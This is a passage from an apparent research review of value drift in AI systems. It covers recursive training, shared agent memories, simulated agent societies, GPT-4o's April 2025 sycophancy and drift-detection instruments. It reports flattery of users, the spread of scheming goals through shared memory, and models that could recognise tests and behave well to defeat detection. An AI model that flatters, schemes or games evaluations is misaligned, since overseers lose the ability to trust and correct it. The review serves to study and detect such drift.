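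This may only be abbreviation, though it looks like a set of rules giving way to a few principles. Truth and curiosity were already prominent in the first prompt, and a model with an eight-word prompt relies on its training for almost everything else. Sonnet found no loss of ability in more than 15 test scenarios, but Stroganov didn't check whether it now resolved conflicts differently. Other models' prompts became longer. One of Grok's grew from 78 to 212 words as it added more causes to promote, and one of GPT-5.1's reached about 2,800 words.

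The customer service agent also drew a broad rule about refunds from a few experiences, and some of the self-edits that Das and colleagues observed turned a rule from one task into a rule for all future tasks. But these agents generalised too far about how to succeed, which is different from weighing their values and finding a principle behind them. There is therefore still very little evidence that reflection itself reorganises an AI system's values.

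*MicroVerse* (2026) describes a simulation that could provide better evidence. Each agent has a profile of its values, moral boundaries, personality and goals, which it can revise only while reflecting on important memories. The simulation records the profile at regular intervals. Researchers could add agents that keep the same kinds of memories but never reflect, and then give both groups unfamiliar conflicts. However, the agents see their original profile whenever they act or reflect, and this fixed point of comparison might make them less likely to change than some deployed systems.

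## Single agents and populations

Most laboratory chains are a single line of descent, while the many copies of a popular assistant may share a memory store, training data or users. Having many copies can reduce the effect of chance, but not of a bias they all share.

### What averaging removes

Suppose a company runs 100 copies of an assistant, each with its own memory and no contact with the others. Each copy's candour score, on the scale from 0 to 10, takes a random step every generation. If a copy learns from 100 answers per generation, and the answers have a standard deviation of 1 point, the step has a standard deviation of 0.1 points. After 100 generations, a single copy's total change has a standard deviation of 1 point. Averaging k independent copies divides the variance by k, so the average change across all 100 copies has a standard deviation of 0.1 points.

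Now suppose that every copy also becomes 0.01 points less candid per generation, perhaps because the same model writes all the notes and tends to soften them. After 100 generations, this bias has lowered each copy's score, and therefore the average, by 1 point. Someone who watched one copy couldn't tell the bias from chance, but in the average of 100 copies it would be ten times the random error.

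Real copies are unlikely to be fully independent, since they have the same weights and their users follow the same news. If the steps of any two copies have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average over k copies is ρ + (1 − ρ)/k times that of one copy. With a correlation of 0.1, 100 copies reduce the variance only about as much as nine independent copies would, and a million copies reduce it no more than ten independent copies would.

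Individual copies can also drift while their average stays stable. Contact between the copies can limit how far they drift from that average. If each copy takes 10 percent of its data from the pooled output of all the copies, the formula for an anchored chain applies, with the population's average in place of the fixed reference. The copies' distance from the average then levels off at a standard deviation of about 0.23 points. But the average can still move, and the shared bias moves it as fast as it would without contact.

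### Eight models that share a pool of text

In *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It*, Liu and Han (2026) tested what happens when different models train on each other's output. They used eight open models from six organisations, each with 1 to 3 billion parameters. In each generation, every model wrote continuations of short human-written prompts, and they mixed the continuations into a pool of 2,100 texts. Every model then trained on the whole pool, starting again from its original weights.

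When all eight models wrote equal shares, they drifted together for five generations. The average agreement between one model's direction and that of the other seven was 0.97, where 1 means exactly the same direction. Common function words, such as "the" and "of", fell from 211 to 78 per thousand words. Other words got longer, and no model started repeating itself.

The rate of function words fell because of a software setting. All eight models wrote with penalties for reusing words, and function words are the words people reuse most. When Liu and Han removed the penalties, the rate rose over the generations instead. Differences between the models could partly cancel out, but the penalties affected all of them.

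It's unclear whether the models were approaching an attractor. On Liu and Han's main measure of similarity, the models moved in parallel, staying about as far apart as they were at the start. But the differences between them shrank by about four-fifths on another measure.

Liu and Han also varied how much of the pool came from one model. They mostly used Phi-2, whose writing differed most from the others', so that any pull towards it would be easy to see. No share of Phi-2's text brought the other models closer to it than equal shares did. To see what changing the share did instead, they traced each model's path in the equal-share run and found the nearest point on that path for the same model in the other runs. This shows how far a model has fallen behind on the equal-share path and how far it has moved off it.

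| Contents of the pool | Generations behind the equal-share run after five generations |
|---|---|
| 28% from Phi-2 | 0.1 and 0.7 (two runs) |
| 50% from Phi-2 | 0.8 and 1.3 |
| 90% from Phi-2 | 2.7 and 2.5 |
| 50% from SmolLM2 | 0.1 and 0.5 |
| 50% from Qwen3-1.7B | None; slightly ahead in both runs |
| 25% human text, 37.5% from Phi-2 | 1.5 (one run) |
| 50% human text, 25% from Phi-2 | 2.4 (one run) |

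When Phi-2 made up 90 percent of the pool, delay accounted for 72 and 64 percent of the extra difference from the equal-share run, after allowing for ordinary variation between runs. The rest came from drift along a different route. At 50 percent, delay and the change of route contributed about equally. Phi-2 drifted slowly when it dominated the pool, so it kept supplying text from an earlier stage of the drift. Qwen3 neither slowed down itself nor slowed the other models, so a dominant model doesn't always slow the drift.

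Human text slowed the models' drift but did not change its direction. Compared with the pool that was half Phi-2, drift was 20 percent lower when human text made up a quarter of the pool and 42 percent lower when it made up half. A chain anchored by human text should eventually level off, but five generations are too few to show whether these chains would have.

The experiment measured writing style, and its design may have limited the dominant model's influence. Each model restarted from its original weights, so that influence couldn't build up. Liu and Han suspect that models need this build-up to converge on a dominant supplier. If values behave like style, the main risk would come from something many developers share, such as raters who prefer confident answers. Using models from several companies wouldn't remove that preference.

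### How a value passes between agents

Agents that work together can also influence each other without training, as in the conversations between two models. *ValueFlow* (Liu, Liu and Shen, 2026) measured this influence for 56 values, using yes-or-no questions and scores from 0 to 10. An agent answered after reading the answers of five others, some of which the researchers had pushed to an extreme. The researchers then fitted a line to predict the agent's score from the average score of the answers it had read. A slope of 1 means the agent's score shifts as much as its peers' average.

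The average slope was about 0.6 for Gemma 3 27B and 0.3 for Llama 3.3 70B. The slope also depended on the value. Qwen3-8B's score for preserving one's public image shifted much more than its scores for true friendship and self-discipline. Varied answers that leaned the same way had more influence than nearly identical ones.

A slope below 1 implies an attractor, as in Perez and colleagues' telephone chains. After five steps, about 7 percent of a shift should remain if the slope is 0.59, and about 90 percent if it is 0.98. When Liu and colleagues arranged agents in successive layers, values with low slopes soon returned to their usual level, while those with high slopes stayed displaced much longer. *Thought Virus* reports a similar result, in which a bias planted in one agent by a seemingly unrelated prompt weakened but persisted as it spread through a network of six agents.

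### When copies share a memory

A shared memory can make such an influence last, and it doesn't necessarily average what the copies write. Suppose each of 100 copies of the travel assistant has a 1 percent chance per month of recording a bad general rule, such as "customers don't want to hear about cheaper flights". With private memories, about one copy a month would adopt such a rule. If the copies share a memory and all follow what is in it, there is a 63 percent chance each month that at least one copy records a bad rule and all 100 adopt it.

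Sharing could also help correct the mistake. A dream that draws on several agents' sessions might include customers who were glad to hear about a cheaper flight, which could lead the dreaming model to discard the rule. The outcome depends on whether the model looks for contradictory evidence or keeps the most confidently worded note.

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* gives an early example of shared memory, in which several Claude Code agents work from the same instruction file. A person can read that file and delete a line. The post's greater concerns are memories that people can't read and updates with no limit on how far they can move an agent from the version its developer tested.

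Selection may occur if some ideas spread better than others. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) bred ideas that agents would pass on, then sent them along chains of agents that kept files but lost their conversations between sessions. The content often changed. In one chain, an appeal about American technology turned into a remark about the computer's operating system, yet agents kept passing it on. Harmful ideas spread less well than harmless ones, and a brief warning in an agent's instructions almost stopped the spread. Because Papadopoulos and colleagues selected ideas for their ability to spread, the experiment doesn't show how often ideas would spread like this by accident.

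In Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, Alex Mallen warns that updates to long-term memory could turn an AI that is aligned, or schemes only occasionally, into one that schemes consistently. He argues that goals involving long-term influence are especially likely to spread, because an agent with such a goal has a reason to pass it on to later copies. If he is right, such a goal could start in one copy and take over a shared memory, even if the average copy had no tendency towards it.

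### Simulated societies

In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, 1,238 simulated people with separate memories discussed topics such as water limits for farmers and the retirement age. Their assigned values came from the World Values Survey, an international study of people's beliefs. By the stricter of two criteria, more than half didn't express their assigned values in their first two conversations. Only about 2 to 6 percent drifted after that, depending on the model.

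The population still became lopsided. The share of personas judged both traditional and focused on survival, meaning physical and economic security, rose with all three models, from 10 percent as assigned to between 18 and 39 percent. The variety among the personas therefore didn't average out the bias. Since so many personas departed from their assigned values at the start, comparing the final values with the assigned ones would overstate the drift. The study's own measure may understate it, because it compares each persona's first two conversations with a full history that includes them and is only about six conversations long.

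In *MicroVerse*, the 25 characters that can revise their own identities all run on Claude Haiku 4.5 and range from deeply helpful to ruthless. They live in a simulated desert, where they can trade with, talk to or attack each other, and they die if they run out of water.

In nine pilot runs, the characters added 111 moral boundaries, or things they said they would not do. Of these, 27 were about self-deception, such as "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy." A shorter experiment varied how much important experience a character had to collect before it could reflect. Five of 25 characters revised their identities at the lowest threshold, two at the middle one and one at the highest. Identities therefore rarely changed, and how often they did depended partly on the threshold.

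At each of the two lower thresholds, the ruthless characters gained two boundaries that protected others. This might reflect a pull back towards the model's training, which would be an attractor. But the setting or the reflection prompt could also explain it, and the researchers haven't yet run the comparison they consider necessary, using agents with no assigned character. Simple counts of boundaries can also mislead. In one pilot run, the ruthless characters had a net gain of nine boundaries overall, but a net gain of only one that protected others.

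Deaths also limit the evidence, because a character that dies early never gets to reflect. In the first three pilot runs, only 3 of 75 characters survived to the end. Although the characters live in a society, the experiments didn't test whether they changed each other. Adding more copies of Haiku wouldn't remove any bias that comes from Haiku.

### Whether a closed society must become unsafe

Wang and colleagues argue that safety must decay in a society of agents that learns only from itself. Their proof starts from the fact that such a society can never have more information about human standards than it started with. It can lose some, because rare safe behaviour may be missing from a generation's data. Wang and colleagues then assume that training on data containing neither the behaviour nor anything similar tends to make the behaviour rarer still.

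This explains how safety could decay, not that it must. The result applies only once some safe behaviour has become so rare that a generation's data often contain none of it. Under the information argument alone, a closed society could avoid any loss, for instance by keeping a frozen copy of the original model to review new outputs. The proof rules this out by assuming that every agent retrains in every round. Wang and colleagues suggest regular checks against the original model. Their definition of safety is also unusually broad, because a society whose safe outputs became more repetitive would count as less safe even if it never did anything harmful.

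Wang and colleagues also ran two closed systems of Qwen3-8B agents for 20 rounds. One used reinforcement learning, and the other stored summaries of the agents' conversations in a memory. Automated attempts to make the agents give harmful answers succeeded more often over time in both systems. With reinforcement learning, the average harmfulness of the answers rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a five-point scale. Truthfulness fell in both systems, and faster in the one with memory. The experiment didn't include an otherwise identical system that received outside data, so it can't show that isolation caused the decline.

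Their other evidence comes from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, which they treat as closed. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) also describes it as having over two million registered agents and no human users. However, *When Agents Talk* (2026) points out that people write the configuration files that determine what these agents believe and how they respond. It cites an estimate that most active accounts may involve human influence.

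*The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) traced six phenomena that went viral on Moltbook. Four showed signs of human involvement, such as irregular posting times or a steep decline after the platform restarted. The platform's design encouraged the fifth, and the evidence on the sixth was mixed. The agents also didn't form long chains. About 94 percent of comments were replies to a post rather than to another comment, and agents almost never commented back.

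Moltbook therefore doesn't meet the condition in the proof, but it could still be unsafe, since some of the people involved may enjoy making agents sound rebellious. Wang and colleagues describe agents joining an invented religion and adding details to a plan to destroy civilisation. These cases show that agents can go along with strange or dangerous posts, but not how often they do so or whether it became more common.

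### A projection of agents at work

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) reports a large effect in groups of agents that handle office work. Systems that had drifted completed 51 percent of their tasks, compared with 87 percent for stable ones. But all 847 workflows were simulated, with no deployed system involved, and Rath describes the results as projections. The limitations section can give a different impression because it says that the data come from financial services and mentions observation windows of up to 18 months, which were also simulated.

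Part of the result also follows from the definitions. Rath classifies systems as drifted or stable using an index that includes how often people have to intervene and how often the agents agree, then reports that drifted systems need more intervention and have more conflicts. The index may still be useful as a list of things to monitor, such as changes in which tools an agent uses, but the figures aren't evidence of how often real agents drift.

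### One agent and one user

A personal assistant that keeps a private memory doesn't average out random variation across users. If each rewrite of its notes draws on 20 conversations, the random change in its candour score per rewrite has a standard deviation of about 0.22 points. If a shared store pooled the conversations of 100 such users, the standard deviation would be about 0.02 points.

A single user's circumstances can also have a large effect. Suppose a man going through a divorce snaps at his assistant whenever it disagrees with him, and the assistant saves a note that he dislikes being contradicted. Other users' conversations might dilute this note in a shared memory store, but in a private one the assistant may stop disagreeing with him, and he then has fewer chances to show that he has changed.

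A developer who tracks only averages could miss the problem. In the copying model, individual assistants drift far apart while their average candour stays the same. To notice this, the developer would have to measure the spread between assistants, which is harder when their memories are private.

Still, a mistake in a private memory affects only one user, and some divergence between assistants is desirable. A user who always wants the cheapest flight shouldn't get an assistant that averages their preferences with those of business travellers.

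### Which deployments resemble which chain

| Deployment | Closest chain | Whether chance averages out | Who a mistake can affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A personal assistant with private memory | A single line with small samples | No | One user |
| Agents that share a memory store | Several lines in close contact | Partly, depending on what the store keeps | Everyone who uses those agents |
| A model retrained on all its users' reactions, such as Composer | A single line with very large samples | Mostly | Every user |
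| Companies whose models train on the same public text | The eight models with a shared pool | Partly | Users of many later models |
| Agents on a network such as Moltbook | Many lines in loose contact, with people changing their instructions | Partly | Mostly the agents that read and save a post |

Composer is a single lineage rather than a population, because its many users all use the same version at once and each version has one successor. Having many users reduces the random error in each update, but it doesn't correct a quirk in the reward, such as the one that led Composer to ask too many questions.

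A random walk is therefore most plausible for private memories, where each rewrite depends on a few conversations. In systems that pool data from many users, a large change is more likely to come from a steady bias. Chance alone would probably move a model like Composer less than it moves laboratory chains that learn from a few thousand texts per generation, but it may move one person's assistant more.

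## What has been observed in systems in use

Outside researchers can rarely inspect a deployed system's weights or training data, so they mostly compare the answers it gives on different dates. Developers know more but publish little of what they know. The best-documented change in a deployed system's values is one its developer had to explain publicly.

### ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. It was more likely than the previous version to please a user when doing so conflicted with candour or the user's own interests. This change meets the definition of value drift, and it happened in a product with 500 million weekly users.

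OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the model's flattery to too much focus on short-term feedback. A second post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the training in more detail. OpenAI scores the model's replies with several reward signals, which cover things like accuracy, safety and whether users like the reply. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including a new reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI's early assessment was that, together, the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The new reward probably made the flattery worse, since users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

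The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

The change was in the direction that the theory of selection predicts when users slightly prefer flattery. But the theory describes a slow build-up over many generations, and this change happened in a single update. A change to the reward caused it, as with Composer's clarifying questions. OpenAI does use some replies written by existing models as training examples, but it did not attribute the change to them in either explanation. Nothing in the episode resembles a random walk or a loss of variety.

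Before its release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and a small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because of the users' response. The user trial was unlikely to catch the problem because it relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, the same kind of approval that the new reward had given more weight. Clymer and colleagues' worry about selecting for alignment with an unreliable measure applies quite well here.

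The fast correction is reassuring only for changes this large. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year after its launch, and none of OpenAI's pre-release tests tracked sycophancy, so a slower rise in sycophancy could have gone unnoticed.

### One model name, two months apart

Developers can also change a model without changing its name. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested how ChatGPT models respond to users with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. Another model, Kimi K2, played the user in 14 scenarios, each with 20 exchanges. The researchers counted harmful behaviours, such as sycophancy and reinforcing a delusion, and helpful ones, such as disagreeing or suggesting outside help.

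Two projects tested GPT-5's chat model using the same scenarios and the same model name, one in August 2025 and the other in October. In August, the model showed about ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour. By October, the ratio had roughly reversed. GPT-4o's results were about the same on both dates, which makes it less likely that a difference in the test procedure caused the reversal.

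OpenAI had probably updated the model, since this name can point to different versions over time. Two measurements can't show whether the change came in one jump or several steps, but a reversal this large in two months doesn't look like small errors slowly accumulating.

The tests in this comparison used the API, the interface for programmers. Kirgis and colleagues also had research assistants paste messages into ChatGPT by hand, and the results differed, even though OpenAI provides these API models for evaluating ChatGPT's behaviour. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in ChatGPT. A long record of a model's API answers could therefore miss a change that affects ChatGPT's users, or show one that doesn't affect them.

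### Comparing successive releases

Several studies compare the values of older and newer models. The largest, *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), gave each of 106 models 150,000 survey-style questions. It converted the answers into scores for ten basic values, such as security and self-direction, and compared the scores with the answers of about 95,000 people in the World Values Survey.

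One study of the GPT, Qwen and Llama families reports that values become more concentrated with each generation and also shift from one release to the next. But its figures for individual GPT models don't show steady narrowing, which weakens the resemblance to the loss of variety in model collapse.

| Model | Spread of its answers | Distance from the human average |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.099 | 1.079 |
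| GPT-4o | 0.116 | 0.952 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.080 | 1.027 |
| GPT-5 | 0.150 | 0.974 |

GPT-5's answers were more spread out than GPT-3.5 Turbo's. The claim that answers narrowed across the GPT family is based on a plot that starts with GPT-2, a 2019 model trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. Much of the narrowing since then may reflect models learning how to answer a survey. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, two of the newest models in the study, had spreads of 0.453 and 0.480, by far the largest among the 22 models with published figures.

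The distances in the table also rise and fall without a clear trend. The models could still have shifted in ways the distances don't show, because two models can be equally far from the human average in different directions.

Even if models' answers have narrowed, recursive training need not be the cause. Zhang and colleagues compared base models with versions of the same models trained to follow instructions, and found that the instruction-trained versions gave more concentrated answers. The training also shifted the models' values, in a direction that depended on the developer's methods. Qwen models moved almost straight towards the human average, while early Llama models moved in a quite different direction.

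Zhang and colleagues call each model's values an attractor, but they mean only that its answers cluster when they ask it repeatedly. That is not evidence that successive models converge. Survey answers also show only the values a model states. Asking a model to reason first changed its scores, so if an older model answers directly and a newer one reasons first, a difference in their scores could come from the settings rather than from their values.

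Smaller studies have mixed results. *The Moving Target* compares three generations each of Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma models on five tests of trustworthiness, and reports much larger changes between successive generations than chance would produce. Its main measure averages the size of the changes and ignores their direction, so it can't distinguish a trend from movement back and forth. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, found that more capable models differed more from a representative human sample in the moral considerations they relied on. Oliver, Crawley and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines*, presented six AI platforms with short moral scenarios and found mostly stable profiles.

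In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) reviews studies of deployed models, including one by Kirgis and colleagues and one by Naser (2026), which traced changes in moral values across released versions of 14 models. Kaplan points out that none of the studies he reviews states how small a change it could detect. The study by Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2024) comes closest, because it reports how often the same version of a model contradicted itself when asked again, which was 2.8 and 7.0 percent of the time for the two models tested.

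### Changes that developers intend

Releases are hard to compare mainly because developers change their models' values on purpose. For example, OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that describes how its models should behave. It trains models partly by rewarding replies that follow the Model Spec, so revising the document can change what later models learn.

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values, as it explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The values are faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care, with faithfulness as the foundation. OpenAI also removed much of the detailed guidance on style, because it wants more capable models to use judgement in cases the instructions don't cover.

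Suppose a researcher compares a model from before this revision with one trained after it. When a user's literal words conflict with their evident purpose, the older model follows the words and the newer one follows the purpose. The comparison would show a change in values, but it would not show whether small errors build up. A series of revisions in the same direction could even make the models seem to be approaching an attractor, when they were only following a document that people kept editing.

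Published guidelines for a model's behavior help outsiders identify some unintended changes. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy in April 2025, so GPT-4o's flattery can't have been a deliberate change of policy. But many changes will involve matters the guidelines don't mention, and outsiders can only guess what the developer intended in those cases.

Deliberate changes can also be responses to earlier drift. After the April episode, OpenAI planned to steer its models explicitly away from sycophancy and to test for it before each release. Kirgis and colleagues found about a third as much harmful behaviour in ChatGPT with GPT-5 as with GPT-4o, and they attribute the improvement to company policy after a public backlash and lawsuits. GPT-5 still averaged nearly one sycophantic behaviour per reply. A developer that corrects its models in this way acts somewhat like anchor data,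 except that it can also change the behaviour it is aiming for. In the retraining experiments, no one intervenes when a generation looks worse than the one before it.

A comparison within a single release avoids this problem, since the weights and the developer's aims stay the same while the context grows.

### Long coding sessions

Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CONTEXTECHO*, looked for such changes in 57 real coding sessions that 29 people had donated. The sessions came from Claude Code and Codex, and ranged from 28 to 2,484 user messages. To measure a change without disturbing the session, the researchers followed three steps:

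1. They copied the conversation as it stood at a certain point.
2. They gave the copy to a model with an unrelated question, such as what its favourite programming language was.
3. They discarded the copy and compared the answer with one that the same model gave after meaningless filler text of the same length.

In a new conversation, a typical assistant might say that it has no preferences, but after a long session it might choose Python. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how closely it matched an AI assistant's usual manner.

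The sessions are real, but the comparison gave all 23 models the same transcript, from one Claude Code session with 1,242 user messages. Most of the models were therefore reading another model's work, so the experiment doesn't show how they would change over a session of their own.

For 17 of the 23 models, the real transcript shifted the score by at least 0.3 points compared with the filler. The shift varied widely, even among models from one company. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 0.83 points, while Claude Opus 4.1 hardly changed. In tests from September 2026, Claude Opus 5 lost 1.20 points and GPT-6 almost none.

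Across all 57 sessions, Ding and colleagues found the change at the first checkpoint, a tenth of the way through, and it declined slightly after that. Most of their tests showed the model only about 30,000 characters of the session, which could have hidden a gradual build-up, but tests with the whole transcript gave the same pattern. Shuffled or unrelated coding sessions had a similar effect, so the order of events in a particular session mattered little. These results fit a quick adjustment to the setting better than a random walk or a slow approach to an attractor.

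Like Composer 2, the agents in these sessions sometimes compacted a long conversation into a summary and continued from it. Across 169 compactions, the average score changed by only 0.03 points, so compaction tended neither to restore the agents' original manner nor to move them further from it. The scores could still follow a random walk, which would widen the spread between sessions without shifting the average.

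A short reminder, inserted once, brought nearly all the models back to the usual manner. But the reminder described the model as an AI assistant with no aesthetic preferences, and several test questions were about preferences, so it practically supplied the expected answers. It also worked on models that had barely changed. In a separate test of strict formatting instructions, a reminder that didn't mention the model's identity worked just as well. The result shows that a developer can easily override this manner, but it doesn't show that the reminder repaired anything.

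The size of the effect also depends on the judge. When Ding and colleagues had five judge models score Claude Sonnet 5 and other targets, the judges disagreed even about whether the average change was positive or negative. A model's willingness to say it likes Python is also weak evidence of what it favours when considerations conflict. For example, an agent could become chattier over a long session and still refuse to delete a customer's data.

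### How to detect drift

A model's answers vary, so testing an unchanged model twice rarely gives identical results. Kaplan's test, published in October 2026, measures this variation first. It has 30 questions about self-interest, such as whether the model would take more access than its task needs, and 30 about whether it accepts being stopped or modified. Each question comes in six wordings. The test also includes 35 harmful requests.

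To measure the false-alarm rate, Kaplan had each of 40 model versions and settings answer everything twice and compared the two sets of answers. The instrument wrongly indicated a change in 2 of the 40 comparisons on self-interest, 1 on oversight and none on harmful requests. It is designed to give a false alarm in about 5 percent of such comparisons, so a developer who ran all three tests on 100 unchanged versions should expect about 15 false alarms.

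The table gives the smallest change, in percentage points, that the instrument would detect 80 percent of the time. It uses one typical comparison for each model and setting.

| Model | Self-interest | Accepting oversight | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, with reasoning | 3.2 | 5.7 | 14.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, without reasoning | 8.0 | 8.7 | 21.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.8 | 11.3 | 19.6 |

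More questions would improve these figures, but detecting a change half as large takes four times as many. A better judge would hardly help, since most of the noise comes from the model being tested. If Qwen with reasoning lost half a point on self-interest with each update, the loss would show up only after about seven updates, and only in a comparison with the original release.

Kaplan then tested whether the instrument could detect a change he had caused. He trained both models on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of answers that were subtly harmful. When three-quarters were harmful, Llama gave the acceptable answer to the self-interest questions 19 percentage points less often than a version trained only on correct advice. Qwen's drop was about 1 point when it reasoned before answering, and 30 points when Kaplan switched its reasoning off.

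So a test can miss a large change if it uses the wrong setting, and businesses do shorten or switch off reasoning to save money. A single overall score can also hide a change. In a preliminary run, Kaplan combined seven traits and found no clear difference, although the score for self-interest alone had fallen by about 18 points. OpenAI had a similar problem in April 2025, when good results on other tests did not show that its model had become sycophantic. Kaplan's main tests don't cover sycophancy, so they might have missed that change too.

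It is unclear how well the instrument would work on commercial systems. Kaplan tested it on two small open models that he had deliberately changed, and didn't test any developer's updates. Two judge models also gave his questions an average rating of 6 out of 7 for how much they looked like a test. The questions that looked most like tests didn't show less drift than the others, which is somewhat reassuring. But a model that recognised the test and deliberately behaved well could defeat this method entirely.

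### Agents that keep their memories

A change in a long-running agent can look like drift but have a much simpler cause. Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, investigated a personal agent called Paul, which ran continuously on Claude Opus 4.5. In February 2026, after a series of automatic check-ins, the agent stopped answering as Paul. It referred to Paul as someone else and claimed it couldn't send messages to its user, who was reading its messages at the time.

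The agent lost its persona, Paul, because of a software fault. When it resumed a session, the software kept the conversation but left out the instructions that told the model it was Paul. Fraile Navarro first suspected that the repetitive check-ins had gradually weakened the persona, but he saw no failures in 46 tries when he replayed them with Paul's instructions in place. Recreating the fault caused failures in 37 of 40 sessions, including all 10 sessions with only one check-in, and more check-ins didn't make failure more likely. Putting the instructions back fixed the problem in all 10 sessions where he tried it.

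Someone who saw only the agent's messages could easily have called this drift. The agent could also seem to recover when it hadn't. In one test, 18 agents went back to chatting normally after the user corrected them, but only one still identified as Paul when asked who was speaking. The study measured identity, not values, but a fault that makes an agent lose its persona could just as well make it lose a rule about protecting customers' money.

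None of these studies measures the values of an agent with persistent memory over months of use. Kirgis and colleagues used temporary chats, which don't carry memories from one conversation to the next, and Ding and colleagues followed single sessions. OpenAI reports that users' saved memories sometimes made sycophancy worse, but it had no evidence that they increased sycophancy in general.

Existing methods could produce such a record. Once a month, a developer could copy the travel assistant's memory, use the copy to test the assistant on a fixed set of choices between a cheap flight and a commission, and then discard the copy so that the assistant would not remember the test. Asking each question twice would show how much the answers vary by chance, and repeating the test with an empty memory would show whether the memory had caused any change. The developer would also need to keep the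 same model throughout, or at least retest with the old memories whenever the model changed.

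## Chain length and timescale

A monthly test of the travel assistant would give 12 measurements a year. A model that changed every five hours, as Composer could, would go through about 1,750 versions in the same period. Most laboratory chains stop after 3 to 100 steps.

| Experiment | What counts as a step | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and Han, reused seeds | Retraining | 3 |
| Liu and Han, eight models sharing text | Retraining | 5 |
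| Gerstgrasser and colleagues | Retraining | At least 8 |
| Shumailov and colleagues | Retraining | 9 |
| Guo and colleagues | Retraining | 10 |
| Le | Retraining | 10 to 12 |
| Roe and colleagues | Retraining | At least 20 in the longest runs |
| Perez and colleagues | Rewriting a text | 50 |
| Lopez-Sola and colleagues | Sending a message | 60 |
| Liu | Attempting a game | 8 |
| *When LLMs Modify Themselves* | Rewriting a prompt | Up to 20, once 101 |
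| Han and colleagues | A round of tasks or games | 3 to 6 |
| Shao and colleagues | Serving a customer | 100 |
| Ding and colleagues | A user's message | 28 to 2,484 |

Ding and colleagues' coding sessions are the exception, but there a step only makes the conversation longer.

An assistant's memories can change even faster than Composer does. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026), a benchmark for assistants with long-term memory, simulates users whose conversations add, alter or delete about 103 memories in a week, 374 in a month and 1,171 in a quarter. At those rates, one person's assistant would make roughly 4,500 to 5,400 changes to its memories a year.

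A ten-generation experiment would cover the first 50 hours of Composer's year only if every step were the same size.

### Why step counts mislead

In each generation of Guo and colleagues' experiment, a model trains on 50,000 passages three times. In batches of 32, that makes about 4,700 adjustments to the weights, all towards the previous generation's text. A Composer update draws on far more text, but Jackson and colleagues describe the reward signal as noisy and say it takes large batches to see progress. Cursor also tests each version against the previous one. A single update therefore probably changes the model only a little, though Jackson and colleagues don't report by how much.

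How quickly chains settle also varies within a single experiment. Guo and colleagues estimate that their chains need 25 to 30 generations to settle. When they cut the data to 5,000 passages, the chains settled by generation 15. Chains also settled faster when word choice was less random.

For an agent with memory, the schedule of rewriting matters as much as the amount of experience. *Useful memories become faulty* describes an agent that condensed correct solutions into lessons. Afterwards, GPT-5.4 failed 54 percent of the ARC-AGI puzzles (a test of abstract reasoning) that it had solved without memory. The same records produced different memories under different rewriting schedules. So an agent that rewrites its notes after each of 100 sessions has been through a much longer chain than one that condenses all 100 at once.

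*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* measures length in tokens instead of steps, and reports that its best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its assigned goal for more than 100,000 tokens. That many tokens could be one long task or hundreds of short chats.

Three quantities would make chains easier to compare:

- **Change per step** is how far the value typically moves, with any consistent bias reported separately from random movement.
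- **Pull per step** is the share of the distance to an anchor or attractor that one step removes.
- **Outside data per step** is the share of the material that comes from outside the loop.

Production updates can't be converted into laboratory generations at a single rate, because bias and random movement add up differently. If one Composer update moves candour a hundredth as far as one laboratory generation does, and every update moves it in the same direction, a year of updates equals 17.5 generations. If the direction is random, the variances add up instead. Each update then adds a ten-thousandth of the variance that a generation adds, so the year equals less than a fifth of one generation.

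A pull toward an attractor can also be too weak to notice in a laboratory and still determine where a deployed system ends up. If each update removed 0.1 percent of the remaining distance to the attractor, ten updates would close 1 percent of the gap, and a year of them would close 83 percent.

Amounts of outside data also have to be converted to a common timescale. If a developer updates a model about 34 times a week, making reference examples 10 percent of the training data in one update each week exerts roughly the same pull as making them 0.3 percent of the data in every update.

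### Telling a weak pull from a random walk

Economists have worked on a version of this problem for five decades. They ask whether a series such as a price is a random walk (has a "unit root") or only close to one. According to *Standing on the Shoulders of Machine Learning* (2021), a test's usefulness depends on how well it handles these close cases, and two standard tests can disagree about the same data.

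Take candour scores that move by a random 0.1 points per step. In one set of chains nothing else happens. In the other, each step also removes 2 percent of the distance from the start, as in an anchored chain. After T steps, the variance of the second set, as a share of the first, is

(1 − 0.98^(2T)) / [T × (1 − 0.98²)]

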